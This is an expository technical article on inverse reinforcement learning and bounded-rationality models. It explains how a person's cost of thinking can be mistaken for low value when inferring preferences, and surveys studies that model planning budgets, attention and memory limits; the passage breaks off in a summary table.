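# Telling the Cost of Thinking Apart from Low Value When Inferring What People Want

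## How one poor choice can mean low value or costly thinking

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent values from what it does. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use it to model how people and animals learn, and to build machines for tasks whose reward is hard to write down. Economists had studied nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The largest published application they know of is Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to improve route quality by 16 to 24%.

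The word "optimal" in Ng and Russell's statement is awkward because the same behavior can have two explanations. A driver who stays on a slow road may like the scenery, or may never have compared the slow road with the fast one because comparing routes takes effort. The first explanation concerns reward, the numbers that represent how much an agent values outcomes, excluding the cost of working out what to do. The second concerns thinking cost, the effort, time or displeasure of carrying out a step of reasoning, expressed in the units of reward.

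### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward R for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. In chess the state is the position on the board and the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A policy assigns each action a probability in each state. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation:

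Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the next action a′.

A perfect planner takes the action with the highest Q every time. Real people in the same situation do different things, so a model that permits only the best action fails at the first deviation. The standard repair is the softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

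π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The temperature, 1/β, sets how random a modelled agent's choices are. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. With two options whose values differ by 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3.

Inverse planning runs such a rule backwards: it infers an agent's reward, goal or limits by asking which of them would make a planner produce the observed behaviour. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, wrote the Bayesian version for goals:

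P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The first factor on the right comes from the planner, which here is a softmax over routes through a maze. The second is the prior, which is how plausible each goal was before anyone moved.

The paper's opening example is a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. A model that allows her only one fixed goal has to give her a low β and treat her as erratic. A model that allows goals to change can explain the turn as a change of mind, and one that allows subgoals can explain it as a stop to post a letter. The same path can therefore be explained by noise or by a richer account of what she wants. In the first experiment, 16 people watched agents move through mazes and rated which of three marked goals each agent was heading for. The models were given the maze and the candidate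 goals and inferred the agent's goal, and the version with changing goals matched people's ratings best. This is evidence about how observers interpret behaviour, but the experiment did not test an inferred reward against a true one.

### A price, a budget or plain error

A bounded planner is a model that turns a reward into behaviour under some limit on thinking. The limit usually takes the form of a price on each computation, a fixed budget of computation, or random error. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, sets out the price and the budget in the same notation. Let L be the loss from the final decision, that is, how far it falls short of the best one available, and let K be the total computation used. An agent who pays a price λ for each unit of computation minimises

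E[ L + λK ]

while an agent with a budget B minimises E[L] subject to K ≤ B.

An agent with a cost of thinking takes another step of thought only when it expects the benefit to exceed the cost, so it leaves a question unexamined when too little depends on the answer. An agent with a planning budget has a fixed limit, such as a search depth or a number of steps, but no cost for each step within it, so it gains nothing by stopping early. Tuisov proves that one more observation cannot raise the expected loss, because the agent is free to ignore it, so the budgeted agent may as well use its whole budget. It chooses badly when the problem requires more planning than the budget allows, however much it cares about the outcome.

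Random error involves no thinking. The softmax agent already has every Q value but sometimes chooses a worse option, most often when the options are close in value. An agent that limits its thinking to save effort also neglects small differences in value, which is one reason its choices are easy to confuse with random error.

Rawat and Rust collect several incompatible explanations that lead to the softmax formula. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), who introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, treated departures from the best action as mistakes. In Rust's econometric model, the agent makes no mistakes but responds to parts of the reward that the analyst cannot see. If those hidden parts follow a certain distribution, the choices look like a softmax to the analyst. Maximum-entropy methods give the agent a direct preference for randomising. Matejka and McKay (2015) derived the formula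 for a one-off choice by an agent for whom learning about the options takes effort. Over sequences of choices the versions differ slightly, since Ramachandran and Amir used the ordinary Q and most of the others use a "soft" Q that accounts for randomness in later choices. A good fit therefore does not show whether the fitted temperature reflects error, hidden value or the cost of thinking.

### Planning what to think about

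When thinking takes time or effort, the agent must also decide which computations to perform and when to stop and act. Researchers call this second problem a meta-level decision process. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes it as interaction with an internal, computational environment, rather than the external environment of an ordinary MDP.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, give a precise form. The states are beliefs, which they represent as the list of results so far. The actions are the available computations plus the act of stopping. Each computation costs c. On stopping, the agent takes the option that looks best on present beliefs and receives its expected value. Writing μᵢ for the expected value of option i and N for the number of computations performed, a strategy for thinking is worth

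E[ −cN + maxᵢ μᵢ ]

with the μᵢ evaluated at the moment of stopping.

The value of computation is the expected improvement in the final choice from one more step of reasoning, before subtracting that step's cost. The agent keeps reasoning until no computation is worth more than it costs. *Learning to select computations* (2017) instead subtracts the cost within its definition of the value, so its agent stops when the value falls to zero, but the behaviour is the same.

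Exact solutions are hard to compute because one step may be worth taking only for the sake of later steps. A common shortcut is the myopic rule, which assumes that at most one more computation will follow. Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal agent computes wherever the myopic agent does. The converse is false, and the myopic agent tends to stop too soon because changing one's mind often takes more than one piece of evidence. They also prove that the optimal agent's expected number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by c.

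In one of their examples, option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and option 3 has a known value. Looking at option 1 or option 2 costs 0.2. If option 3 is worth 0, looking at option 1 improves the expected value of the final choice by 0.25, and looking at option 2 doesn't improve it. If option 3 is worth 1, looking at option 2 improves it by 0.375, and looking at option 1 still improves it by 0.25. The agent's attention therefore moves from option 1 to option 2, although neither has changed. So it would be a mistake to assume that an agent dislikes an option just because the agent didn't examine it.

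### The two-option example

Option A is worth 5. Option B is equally likely to be worth v or 0, where v is between 5 and 10. The person can look at B first to learn its value, at a cost of c.

Without looking, B is worth v/2 on average, which is less than 5, so the person takes A. After looking, the person takes B if it turned out to be worth v and A if it turned out to be worth 0, for an average of (v + 5)/2. The value of computation is the difference, (v − 5)/2, and the net value of looking is

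(v − 5)/2 − c

Take someone for whom v = 8 and c = 2. The net value is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Take someone else, with v = 6 and c = 1, and it is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The person with v = 8 would gain a good deal from B but finds looking expensive; the person with v = 6 finds looking cheaper and has less to gain. Both should take A unseen. If they decide whether to look by a softmax over the two net values, −0.5 for looking and 0 for not looking, both look with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.5β)). Any pair with c = (v − 4)/2 does the same:

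| v | c | Value of looking | Net value | Chance of looking at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 8 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 9 | 2.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 38% |

Repeating the experiment a million times does not help tell low value from costly thinking. A Bayesian analysis does not help either, because pairs of v and c that predict the behaviour equally well keep the relative odds the prior gave them. If the temperature is also unknown, even more combinations fit equally well. For example, v = 8, c = 2 and β = 2 predict the same 27% rate of looking as v = 6, c = 1.5 and β = 1.

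The tie depends on the set-up. The softmax applies only to the decision to look, and the person then takes the better option without error, as in the process that Hay and colleagues define. If the person also made errors in the final choice, they would make fewer at v = 8 than at v = 6, and we could tell the two apart from the data. We could also do so with a known change in the stakes. The trade-off is also specific to the priced model. Someone with a planning budget of one free look would use it for any v above 5, and someone with a budget of zero would never look, so in a budget model we learn nothing about v from a refusal to look.

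Suppose an analyst leaves looking out of the model altogether. The analyst takes only the occasions on which B was in fact worth v, assumes the person knew it, and fits a softmax over A and B with the correct β. The person took B only after looking, so at β = 1 they chose it on 38% of those occasions. The value of v that reproduces this rate is 4.5, so the fitted model ranks B below A even though the true value may be 8 or 6. The analyst has mistaken the cost of finding out for a dislike of B. This is misspecification, a mismatch between the planner assumed in the inference and the process that produced the behaviour.

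### Ambiguities that remain for a perfect planner

Inverse reinforcement learning has trouble identifying rewards even when thinking takes the agent no time or effort. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so is consistent with any behaviour. Less trivially, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, as does adding the same constant to every reward in a process that never ends.

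Ng and colleagues described a larger family in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over two steps the additions come to γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)], and the terms in s₁ cancel. The same happens all along the path until only −Φ(s₀) is left, which the agent's actions cannot affect. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best one stays best. Adding terms of this kind is called reward shaping. The paper also proves that, without further assumptions about the MDP, only shaping and positive linear rescaling are guaranteed to keep the best policy best.

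A softmax agent reveals slightly more. Doubling the rewards makes its choices sharper, so the scale of the rewards can be inferred if β is known. If β is unknown, halving it cancels the doubling, so the scale can't be inferred. Choices still don't reveal shaping, because the policy depends only on differences between actions in the same state, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics, shaping and changes to events that never occur account for all of the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust demonstrate how little a good fit proves. If the "reward" of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, that reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly, whatever the person values.

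Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward of one anchor action in each state. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model still fits the data perfectly but gives wrong rewards, and may give wrong predictions when circumstances change. Another approach is to observe behavior in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics are enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

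None of this explains the tie in the two-option example. The bad version of B is worth 0 and A is worth 5, which fixes both the constant and the scale. In a single choice between A and B, shaping would move both options by the same amount. But the gap between a good B and A is 3 on one reading and 1 on the other.

The tie looks like shaping in the meta-level process. Suppose v = 8 and c = 2, and Φ is 2 for the belief "B is good" and 0 for every other belief. After shaping, stopping to take a good B gives a reward of 6, and looking has a cost of 0 when the news is good and 2 when it is bad, or 1 on average. The result is the pair v = 6, c = 1. Shaping is harmless as long as every entry in the table counts as reward, but not when the analyst needs to know which entries are reward and which are the cost of thinking.

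Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a test by grouping all the rewards that would produce the same data and asking whether they all give the same answer in the intended application. For example, v = 8 with c = 2 and v = 6 with c = 1 are equally good for predicting whether the person will look next time in the same situation. But they give different answers if an assistant offers to look at B for the person for a fee of 1. The information is worth 1.5 to the person with v = 8, who should accept, and 0.5 to the person with v = 6, who should decline.

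### Identifiability and the two recovery tests

A quantity is identifiable if, under the model's assumptions, unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. In the two-option example with β known, the net value of looking is identifiable, but v and c are not separately identifiable. Data that don't identify a quantity can still narrow its possible values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) observes an agent in several environments and derives inequalities that the agent's utility and cost of acquiring information must jointly satisfy, which yields a set of admissible values for each.

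Because real studies have limited data, researchers also use parameter recovery, which means simulating behaviour with known parameters and checking whether fitting returns them. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* describes the usual routine: fit the model to real participants, simulate new data from the fitted values, fit the model again, and compare the two sets of estimates. Results vary, even within one study. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports correlations of 0.948 and 0.996 between true and recovered values for the two parameters of its best model. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, fitting recovered the average hidden value of the items in a preference task well, but the spread between items poorly. The spread was only modestly recoverable even in simulations without noise,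 so more data would not have fixed the problem.

The two-option example would fail in the same way. If an analyst simulates a person with v = 8 and c = 2 and then fits both parameters, the fitting routine may return any row of the table above. If the analyst fixes c at 2 beforehand, the estimate of v is 8 and recovery looks excellent. But fixing c at 1 for a real person whose cost is 2 gives an estimate of 6, and nothing in the fit would reveal the error.

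Model recovery simulates behaviour from several models and checks whether fitting picks the one that produced it. *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs* had only 26 two-way choices per person and four or five parameters per model, which gave reason to doubt that the models could be told apart. It simulated 1,000 people from each of four models, and the comparison found the right model more than 87% of the time. The two-option example would fare worse. Suppose a "cost" model holds v at 8 and fits c, while a "value" model holds c at 1 and fits v. At net value −0.5, each would reproduce the other's data exactly, so the comparison could do no better than chance.

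Both tests use simulated people who follow one of the candidate models. Good recovery shows that the data would be sufficient if real people also followed one of these models, but it doesn't show that they do. Researchers can directly test whether the inferred reward is accurate only by comparing it with a reward known from another source.

Researchers draw three different conclusions from this. One is that the analyst should model the person's limits explicitly, because leaving them out makes the cost of thinking look like low value, as in the fitted 4.5 above. Another, supported by formal proofs, is that behaviour alone can never separate the two, so the analyst needs assumptions or some other kind of evidence. The third is that behaviour can separate them if the data contain the right variation, such as changes in the stakes or in the effort of looking that affect one quantity but not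 the other.

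## The case for modelling a person's limited planning

Suppose a driver takes the slow road to work ten days in a row because he has never compared it with the fast one. An analyst considers two possible rewards, one in which the fast road is better by 1 and one in which the slow road is better by 1. The analyst models the driver as a softmax planner with β = 1 who knows both roads. Under this model, the driver takes the slow road with probability 27% if he prefers the fast road and 73% if he prefers the slow one, so each trip multiplies the odds in favour of the slow road by about 2.7. After ten trips the odds are about 22,000 to 1. If the driver would actually prefer the fast road, further trips only make the analyst more confident of the wrong answer.

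A higher temperature does not solve this. It weakens the evidence from each trip, but at best it leaves the two rewards equally likely. It also implies that the driver picks roads almost at random, which ten identical trips contradict. Softmax treats errors as independent from day to day, so it can explain a repeated mistake only through the reward. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets smoking. A model can predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

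An analyst who models a person as a bounded planner can allow for mistakes without letting any reward fit any behaviour, because the planner makes only the mistakes that its limit would cause. For example, a planner that looks five moves ahead can miss an exit six moves away, but not one two moves away. If it walks past the near exit, the analyst can still conclude that it doesn't want that exit.

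Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, illustrated the point with an agent in a maze. When a blue star and an orange star are both easy to find, the agent goes to the orange one. In another maze, the best route to the orange star is just as short but harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue one. A softmax over the true values of the actions gives the same probabilities in both mazes because those values haven't changed, but an agent that looks only a few positions ahead would behave differently in the two, as this one does. The agent needs a hint about which way to turn for the orange star, but an assistant that inferred its preference from its last choice alone would guide it to the blue one.

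### Running a flawed planner backwards

The inference has the same form as ordinary inverse planning, with the limits added to the list of unknowns:

P(reward, limits | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward, limits) × P(reward, limits)

The analyst proposes a reward and a set of limits, runs the planner they define, and calculates the probability that it would produce the observed actions. The analyst repeats this for many combinations of reward and limits, then weights each result by the combination's prior to find how probable each combination is given those actions. If the planner has hidden internal states, such as a half-finished plan or a fading memory, the analyst sums the probabilities over all the possible states.

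In Evans and colleagues' version, an agent has a utility for each outcome, beliefs about the world, a noise level and a rate k at which it discounts the future. The agent discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward at delay d by 1 + kd. If k is 1 per day, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. At delays of 30 and 31 days, the same two sums are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the $110, but on day 30 it takes the $100 instead. A "Naive" agent doesn't foresee this change, while a "Sophisticated" agent does and plans around it.

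In their example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and eats there. Another branch of the same shop was closer to her starting point, so her route was poor whether she preferred donuts or the café. Assuming Alice knows the area and the two branches are equally good, either she is very erratic, or she is Naive and values the café more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them. Beth, who is Sophisticated, takes a longer route to the café to avoid walking past the donuts.

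The advantage of this model is clearest over several visits. Evans and colleagues gave it three episodes in which the same agent ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by Beth's longer route. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts and could explain the café visit only as noise.

The researchers had made up the episodes, so there was no true reward to check this answer against, and they compared it with the judgements of 50 people instead. Of these, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, but the reported margin of 7 points either way includes an even split. A separate experiment gave clearer support. The researchers showed 120 people one of the two routes after earlier episodes in which the agent had gone straight to the café, and they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding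 it, as the most plausible explanation. These results show that the model's explanations of behaviour roughly match people's. But people could share the model's errors, and the researchers listed finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

### Agents that plan a little, act, and plan again

Evans and colleagues' agents have false beliefs and inconsistent preferences, but searching for a plan takes them no effort. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) limits the search itself. Its agent draws a random planning budget, the number of states it will examine before it acts. It tends to examine states that seem to lie on an efficient route to the goal, and when the budget runs out, it follows the best partial plan it has. It plans again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. The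 budget averages 38 states with the paper's main settings.

An agent with limited planning can fail to reach its goal at all. In one puzzle, an agent has to collect keys, each of which opens one door, to reach one of three coloured gems. It uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without noticing that it needed to collect two other keys first. A method that considers only successful plans can't explain this mistake, but a short search for a plan to reach the blue gem can easily produce it.

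To infer the goal, the observer simulates many such planners alongside the real agent:

1. The observer starts with a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a possible goal and an empty plan. The main experiments used ten per goal.
2. When the agent moves, the observer extends only the hypothetical plans that have run out or that did not anticipate the current state, using the same limited search that the agent is assumed to use.
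3. The observer raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted the observed move and lowers the weight of the others.
4. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the observer copies them and drops the weakest. The total weight on each goal is its estimated probability.

This saves a lot of computation because the observer never has to find the best action for every goal in every state. It also handles backtracking better than a softmax over actions. On one path, the agent picked up a key, set off, and then went back for another key that was needed only for the blue gem. Softmax noise makes undoing an earlier step fairly likely under any goal, so Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning continued to favour the yellow gem. The bounded planner rarely sets off and turns back without a reason, so the observer using it switched to blue. In a pilot with eight people, inferences from the bounded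 planner correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement over ten paths, compared with 0.51 for the softmax model.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also used simulated agents to check the inferred goals against the true ones. Some agents planned optimally, and others used the bounded planner with exactly the settings the observer assumed. The table gives the percentage of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first, after one quarter and after three quarters of the path.

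| Task | Possible goals | Bounded planner | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | The same, given the paths in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 53, 67 | 33, 92 | 42, 86 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74, 74 | 33, 33 | 44, 80 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 78, 91 | 42, 56 | 73, 96 |
| Detecting intrusions | 20 | 65, 87 | 5, 5 | 94, 100 |

The ordinary baseline did badly on the larger tasks mostly because its planning calculation had not converged. The version in the last column avoids this problem by concentrating its calculation on the states the agent actually visited, which no observer could know ahead of time. The bounded planner was ahead of this version in three of the four tasks at the one-quarter point, but behind it in all four by the three-quarter point. The results therefore support the claim that a bounded planner lets inference run with little computation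 and often gives an early answer. They are weaker evidence that modelling the agent's mistakes makes the final answer more accurate.

The observer assumed the planner's settings throughout, and some wrong assumptions made its inferences less accurate. When the block-stacking agents guided their search with a cruder rule than the observer assumed, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. On paths from five real people, accuracy was 79% in the gem puzzles and 73% in the block task, which is encouraging because nobody had fitted the planner to those people.

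*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) allows for mistakes at three points instead of one. An agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, plan badly because its planning resources are limited, or carry out an action it didn't intend. Someone who wants salt might pick up the sugar because the jars look alike, search the wrong cupboard because they didn't stop to think, or knock the jar over while reaching for it. The person wants salt in each case, but a helper would respond differently to each mistake. Alanqary and colleagues wanted to explain how people understand one another, so their work, like the comparison with human judges above, is mainly evidence about observers.

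### Inferring the budget as well

Jacob and colleagues took the further step of learning how much each agent plans. They assumed that an agent draws a new budget b before every action from its own distribution, p(b | ηᵢ), where ηᵢ stands for the settings of that distribution for agent i. The analyst can't see the budget, so the probability of an action is an average over all possible budgets. The log-likelihood of the data is

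Σ log [ Σ_b p(b | ηᵢ) π(a | s; R, b) ]

where the outer sum runs over every observed action and π(a | s; R, b) is the probability that a planner with reward R and budget b takes action a in state s. The analyst chooses R and all the ηᵢ to make this as large as possible.

For example, suppose an agent looks one step ahead half of the time and five steps ahead the other half. It turns left with probability 0.9 when it looks one step ahead and with probability 0.2 when it looks five steps ahead. The overall probability of a left turn is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If the agent does turn left, the probability that it looked only one step ahead rises from 50% to 0.45/0.55, or 82%. A long series of such observations shows how far ahead the agent tends to look, provided that the assumed reward is right.

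Jacob and colleagues compute the inner sum without a separate run of the planner for every budget. They use any-time algorithms, which can stop at any point and still return a usable answer. Such an algorithm produces a sequence of intermediate results, each a small extension of the one before. A search to depth 6, for instance, starts from the positions at the edge of the search to depth 5 and adds their neighbours. The analyst can therefore run the planner once to the largest budget and record the action probabilities along the way. If each extension counts as one step, a single run to budget 20 takes 20 steps, while separate runs for budgets 1 to 20 take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210.

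Their first test was a maze with five exits, each with its own reward. They simulated agents that searched to depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and tried to infer the depths and the rewards of the exits. The analyst knew the formula the agents used to estimate a position's value. The model that inferred search depth predicted 44% of the agents' actions in new positions. A softmax model with a fitted temperature predicted 20%, and a model that assumed a depth of 20 for every agent predicted 16%. The inferred depths were almost exactly right, whereas the fitted temperatures did not differ significantly between agents that searched to depth 1 and those that searched to depth 20.

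The inferred rewards were less accurate than the inferred budgets. Jacob and colleagues suggest that, because the budgets were so accurate, the remaining prediction errors came entirely from the inferred rewards of the exits. That is probably too strong, since the simulated agents chose by softmax and even a perfect model would have mispredicted some of their actions. The main results compare only the budgets with their true values. Because the true reward was known and the experiment inferred both the reward and the limits, it could have tested directly whether modelling limits makes the inferred rewards more accurate, but that comparison is missing.

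The researchers then applied the method to people. In a game with 46,994 rounds, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. The budget is the number of times the speaker reasons about how the listener will interpret the words. The inferred budgets were higher for more successful pairs of players, and speakers seemed to go beyond literal descriptions only when the colours were hard to tell apart. The model with a budget identified the intended colour about as accurately as the one with a fitted temperature. Its accuracy was 84.0% against 83.9% when the researchers grouped players by skill, and 82.7% against 83.5% when they grouped rounds by difficulty.

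For chess, they first used about 6 million human moves to learn how good each position is. They then held those values fixed and fitted only the amount of search, using about 75,000 further moves. The resulting model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for a model that fitted how widely players explore instead of how long they search, and 42.1% for a model without any search. The gain is small, but the inferred amount of search increased with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move. The model had no built-in assumption that longer games allow more thought, so this pattern is good evidence that the inferred amount of search measures something real about planning. It is little evidence about reward, because the goal of winning and the values of positions were set beforehand.

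### Limits on attention and memory

A person may also plan badly because they plan with an incomplete picture of the situation. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, modelled a driver who decides which objects on the road to think about and then plans as if the others didn't exist. Let C be the set of objects the driver thinks about. Its value is

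V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢ nᵢ(C)

Here V(C) is the reward the driver can actually expect from the plan made with C, and |C| is the number of objects in C, so each object adds 1 to the thinking cost. The last term represents habits of attention, where nᵢ(C) is the number of visible objects of type i in C. A negative λᵢ means the driver tends to overlook that type. The driver picks a set by softmax at the start of the trip and keeps it throughout.

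In one of their scenarios, the best route avoids two patches of ice. A driver with λ = −10 for ice drives over the first patch and avoids the second. A driver with λ = −100 drives over both and risks sliding into parked cars. An analyst who assumes full attention has to conclude from these routes that the drivers like ice, or at least don't mind it.

To infer the habits, the analyst adds up the probability of the observed route over every set of objects the driver might have had in mind, much as Jacob and colleagues do over budgets. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, traffic cones and parked cars. For each driver, they generated 125 trips across 25 road layouts and estimated the three weights together, with the reward known. They recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but the weight for parked cars less well.

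More consequential biases were harder to identify because, when the stakes were high, the driver thought about the object regardless of the bias. Hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100 and ends the trip, while hitting a cone carries a penalty of only 10. Suppose that overlooking a certain parked car lowers the value of the plan by 150, and overlooking a certain cone lowers it by 10. After subtracting the thinking cost of 1, the log-odds of thinking about the car are 149 + λ, where λ is the bias weight. This is at least 99 for every weight in the study, so the driver always thinks about the car and the route reveals nothing about λ. For the cone the log-odds are 9 + λ, which ranges from −41 to 59, so a driver with a strong habit of ignoring cones behaves differently from one without it. An analyst can therefore measure a planning limit only where it changes what the person does.

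Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could reproduce a driver's behaviour without modelling attention. They picked one layout and generated 100 trips by a driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice. They gave the standard method the true rewards and let it fit a bonus for driving on ice, a temperature, a rate of random actions and a discount factor. The original driver visited two patches of ice about equally often, but the fitted driver visited mainly the first, moved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the destination.

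This result proves that a plausible reward can fail to imitate limited attention, but it comes from a single layout that the researchers chose for the purpose. The standard method could also change the reward only in limited ways. A reward that can vary for every action in every state can match how often the driver takes each action in each state, as Rawat and Rust's example showed. It would still miss patterns that arise because the driver keeps one picture of the road for the whole trip. But the analyst usually couldn't tell from the fit that the bonuses for ice were really lapses of attention.

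The approach also works in more realistic traffic. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers, each paying attention to one other vehicle at a time, in ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The other vehicles followed the recorded paths of human drivers. From 80 trips per simulated driver, or about 12 minutes of driving, the researchers reliably recovered three habits that determined which vehicle the driver attended to. They leave tests on human behaviour and joint inference of reward and attention to future work.

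Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) did something similar for memory in *More Than Irrational*. Their agent has to look at an object in one room, remember it and walk to the matching end of a T-shaped corridor. At every step, each stored sighting of the object has a probability θ of being lost. The agent acts sensibly on what it still remembers and has learned how unreliable its memory is. With θ = 0, it looks once and goes straight to the right end. At 0.4 it spends longer looking, and at 0.7 it sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. At θ = 1 it guesses without looking.

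The observer must track both the fixed value of θ and the changing contents of the agent's memory. Zhu and colleagues keep a collection of possible values of θ and, for each one, a collection of possible memories. After each action, they increase the weight of the combinations that made the action likely. Over 100 steps, the average error in θ fell to 0.0087, with 90% of the improvement in the first 45 steps. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the method took some time to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6 because the two values produce similar actions.

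They used these estimates in a simulated assistant that could remind the agent of what it had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell it where to go. The assistant learned to give no help to agents with good memories, to give more reminders and directions to moderately forgetful ones, and to rely more on directions with agents whose θ was 0.9 or more, who would forget a reminder at once. This illustrates why someone might want to know a person's limits as well as their goals.

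It also shows how much the inference depends on knowing the reward. An agent with no memory walks to one end of the corridor without looking at the object, and so does an agent with a perfect memory that is equally happy at either end. Only the first needs help, in the form of directions. Zhu and colleagues' observer knows that only the matching end gives a reward, so it never has to choose between these explanations.

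### Inferring a whole task from a few demonstrations

The opposite approach is to assume how a person plans and infer a rich description of what they want. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses this approach to teach robots from one to three demonstrations. It represents the goal as a short computer program, such as one that puts the utensils in a pot, upright and in order of size. An AI model that processes images and text proposes candidate programs. A planner then scores each program by estimating how reasonable the demonstration would be if that program were the true goal, and the AI model uses the scores to propose better candidates.

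The assumed planner is imperfect at two levels, with a separate temperature for each. It first picks a strategy, such as the order in which to move things, and then the exact movements. It judges a strategy by how easy it is to carry out in general:

F = −(1/β) log [ average of exp(−β × cost) over sampled movements ]

with failed attempts contributing zero to the average. Strategies with a lower F are more likely. Take β = 1 and a strategy whose movements always cost 1, so that F = 1. Another strategy costs nothing in one attempt out of ten and fails in the rest. Its F is −log 0.1, or 2.3, so the planner usually avoids it even though its best outcome is cheaper. An analyst who looked only at the best outcome would wonder why the demonstrator had passed up the free option, and might invent a preference to explain it.

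A detour is also informative only in comparison with alternative plans. If a demonstrator moves a mug by a roundabout route when a direct one was available, they probably had a reason to pass through the places in between. If the direct route was blocked, we learn nothing about their goals from the detour. Similarly, if the mug stays upright all the way, that is evidence that the demonstrator wanted it upright, because few easy ways of moving it would have kept it upright by chance.

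Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on 35 two-dimensional tasks, with demonstrations by people operating the system remotely. The baseline used the same kind of AI model to propose and revise programs, but without the planner's scores. On the 25 tasks that mainly involved spatial reasoning, the inferred program led to correct behaviour in new scenes 30% of the time after one demonstration, compared with 19% for the baseline. After three demonstrations, the figures were 59% and 22%. On tasks that added conditions or counting, they were 24% and 14%. On four longer tasks with a real robot arm, the method found the right goal in three and the baseline found none.

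This is the strongest evidence in the group that inverse planning can recover what real people were trying to do, because the researchers knew the intended task and compared the inferred program with it. It is weaker evidence for modelling people's limits. The baseline has no planner-based scores, so the comparison doesn't measure how much worse a planner without limits would have done. The people were also demonstrating a task, which gave them a reason to make their goal obvious.

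### What each study held fixed

The studies differ in which side of the problem they treated as unknown and in whether anyone could check the answer.

| Study | Reward or goal | Limits | Whose behaviour | Check against a true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Inferred | Beliefs and discounting inferred | Invented examples | None; comparison with human judges |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Inferred from 3 to 20 options | Fixed | Simulated agents and five people | Goal |
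| Jacob and colleagues, maze | Inferred | Search depth inferred | Simulated agents | Search depth, but not reward |
| Jacob and colleagues, colours | Aim of the game known; word meanings learned | Rounds of reasoning inferred | People | Intended colour, but not the limit |
| Jacob and colleagues, chess | Learned first, then fixed | Amount of search inferred | People | None; comparison with ratings and time limits |
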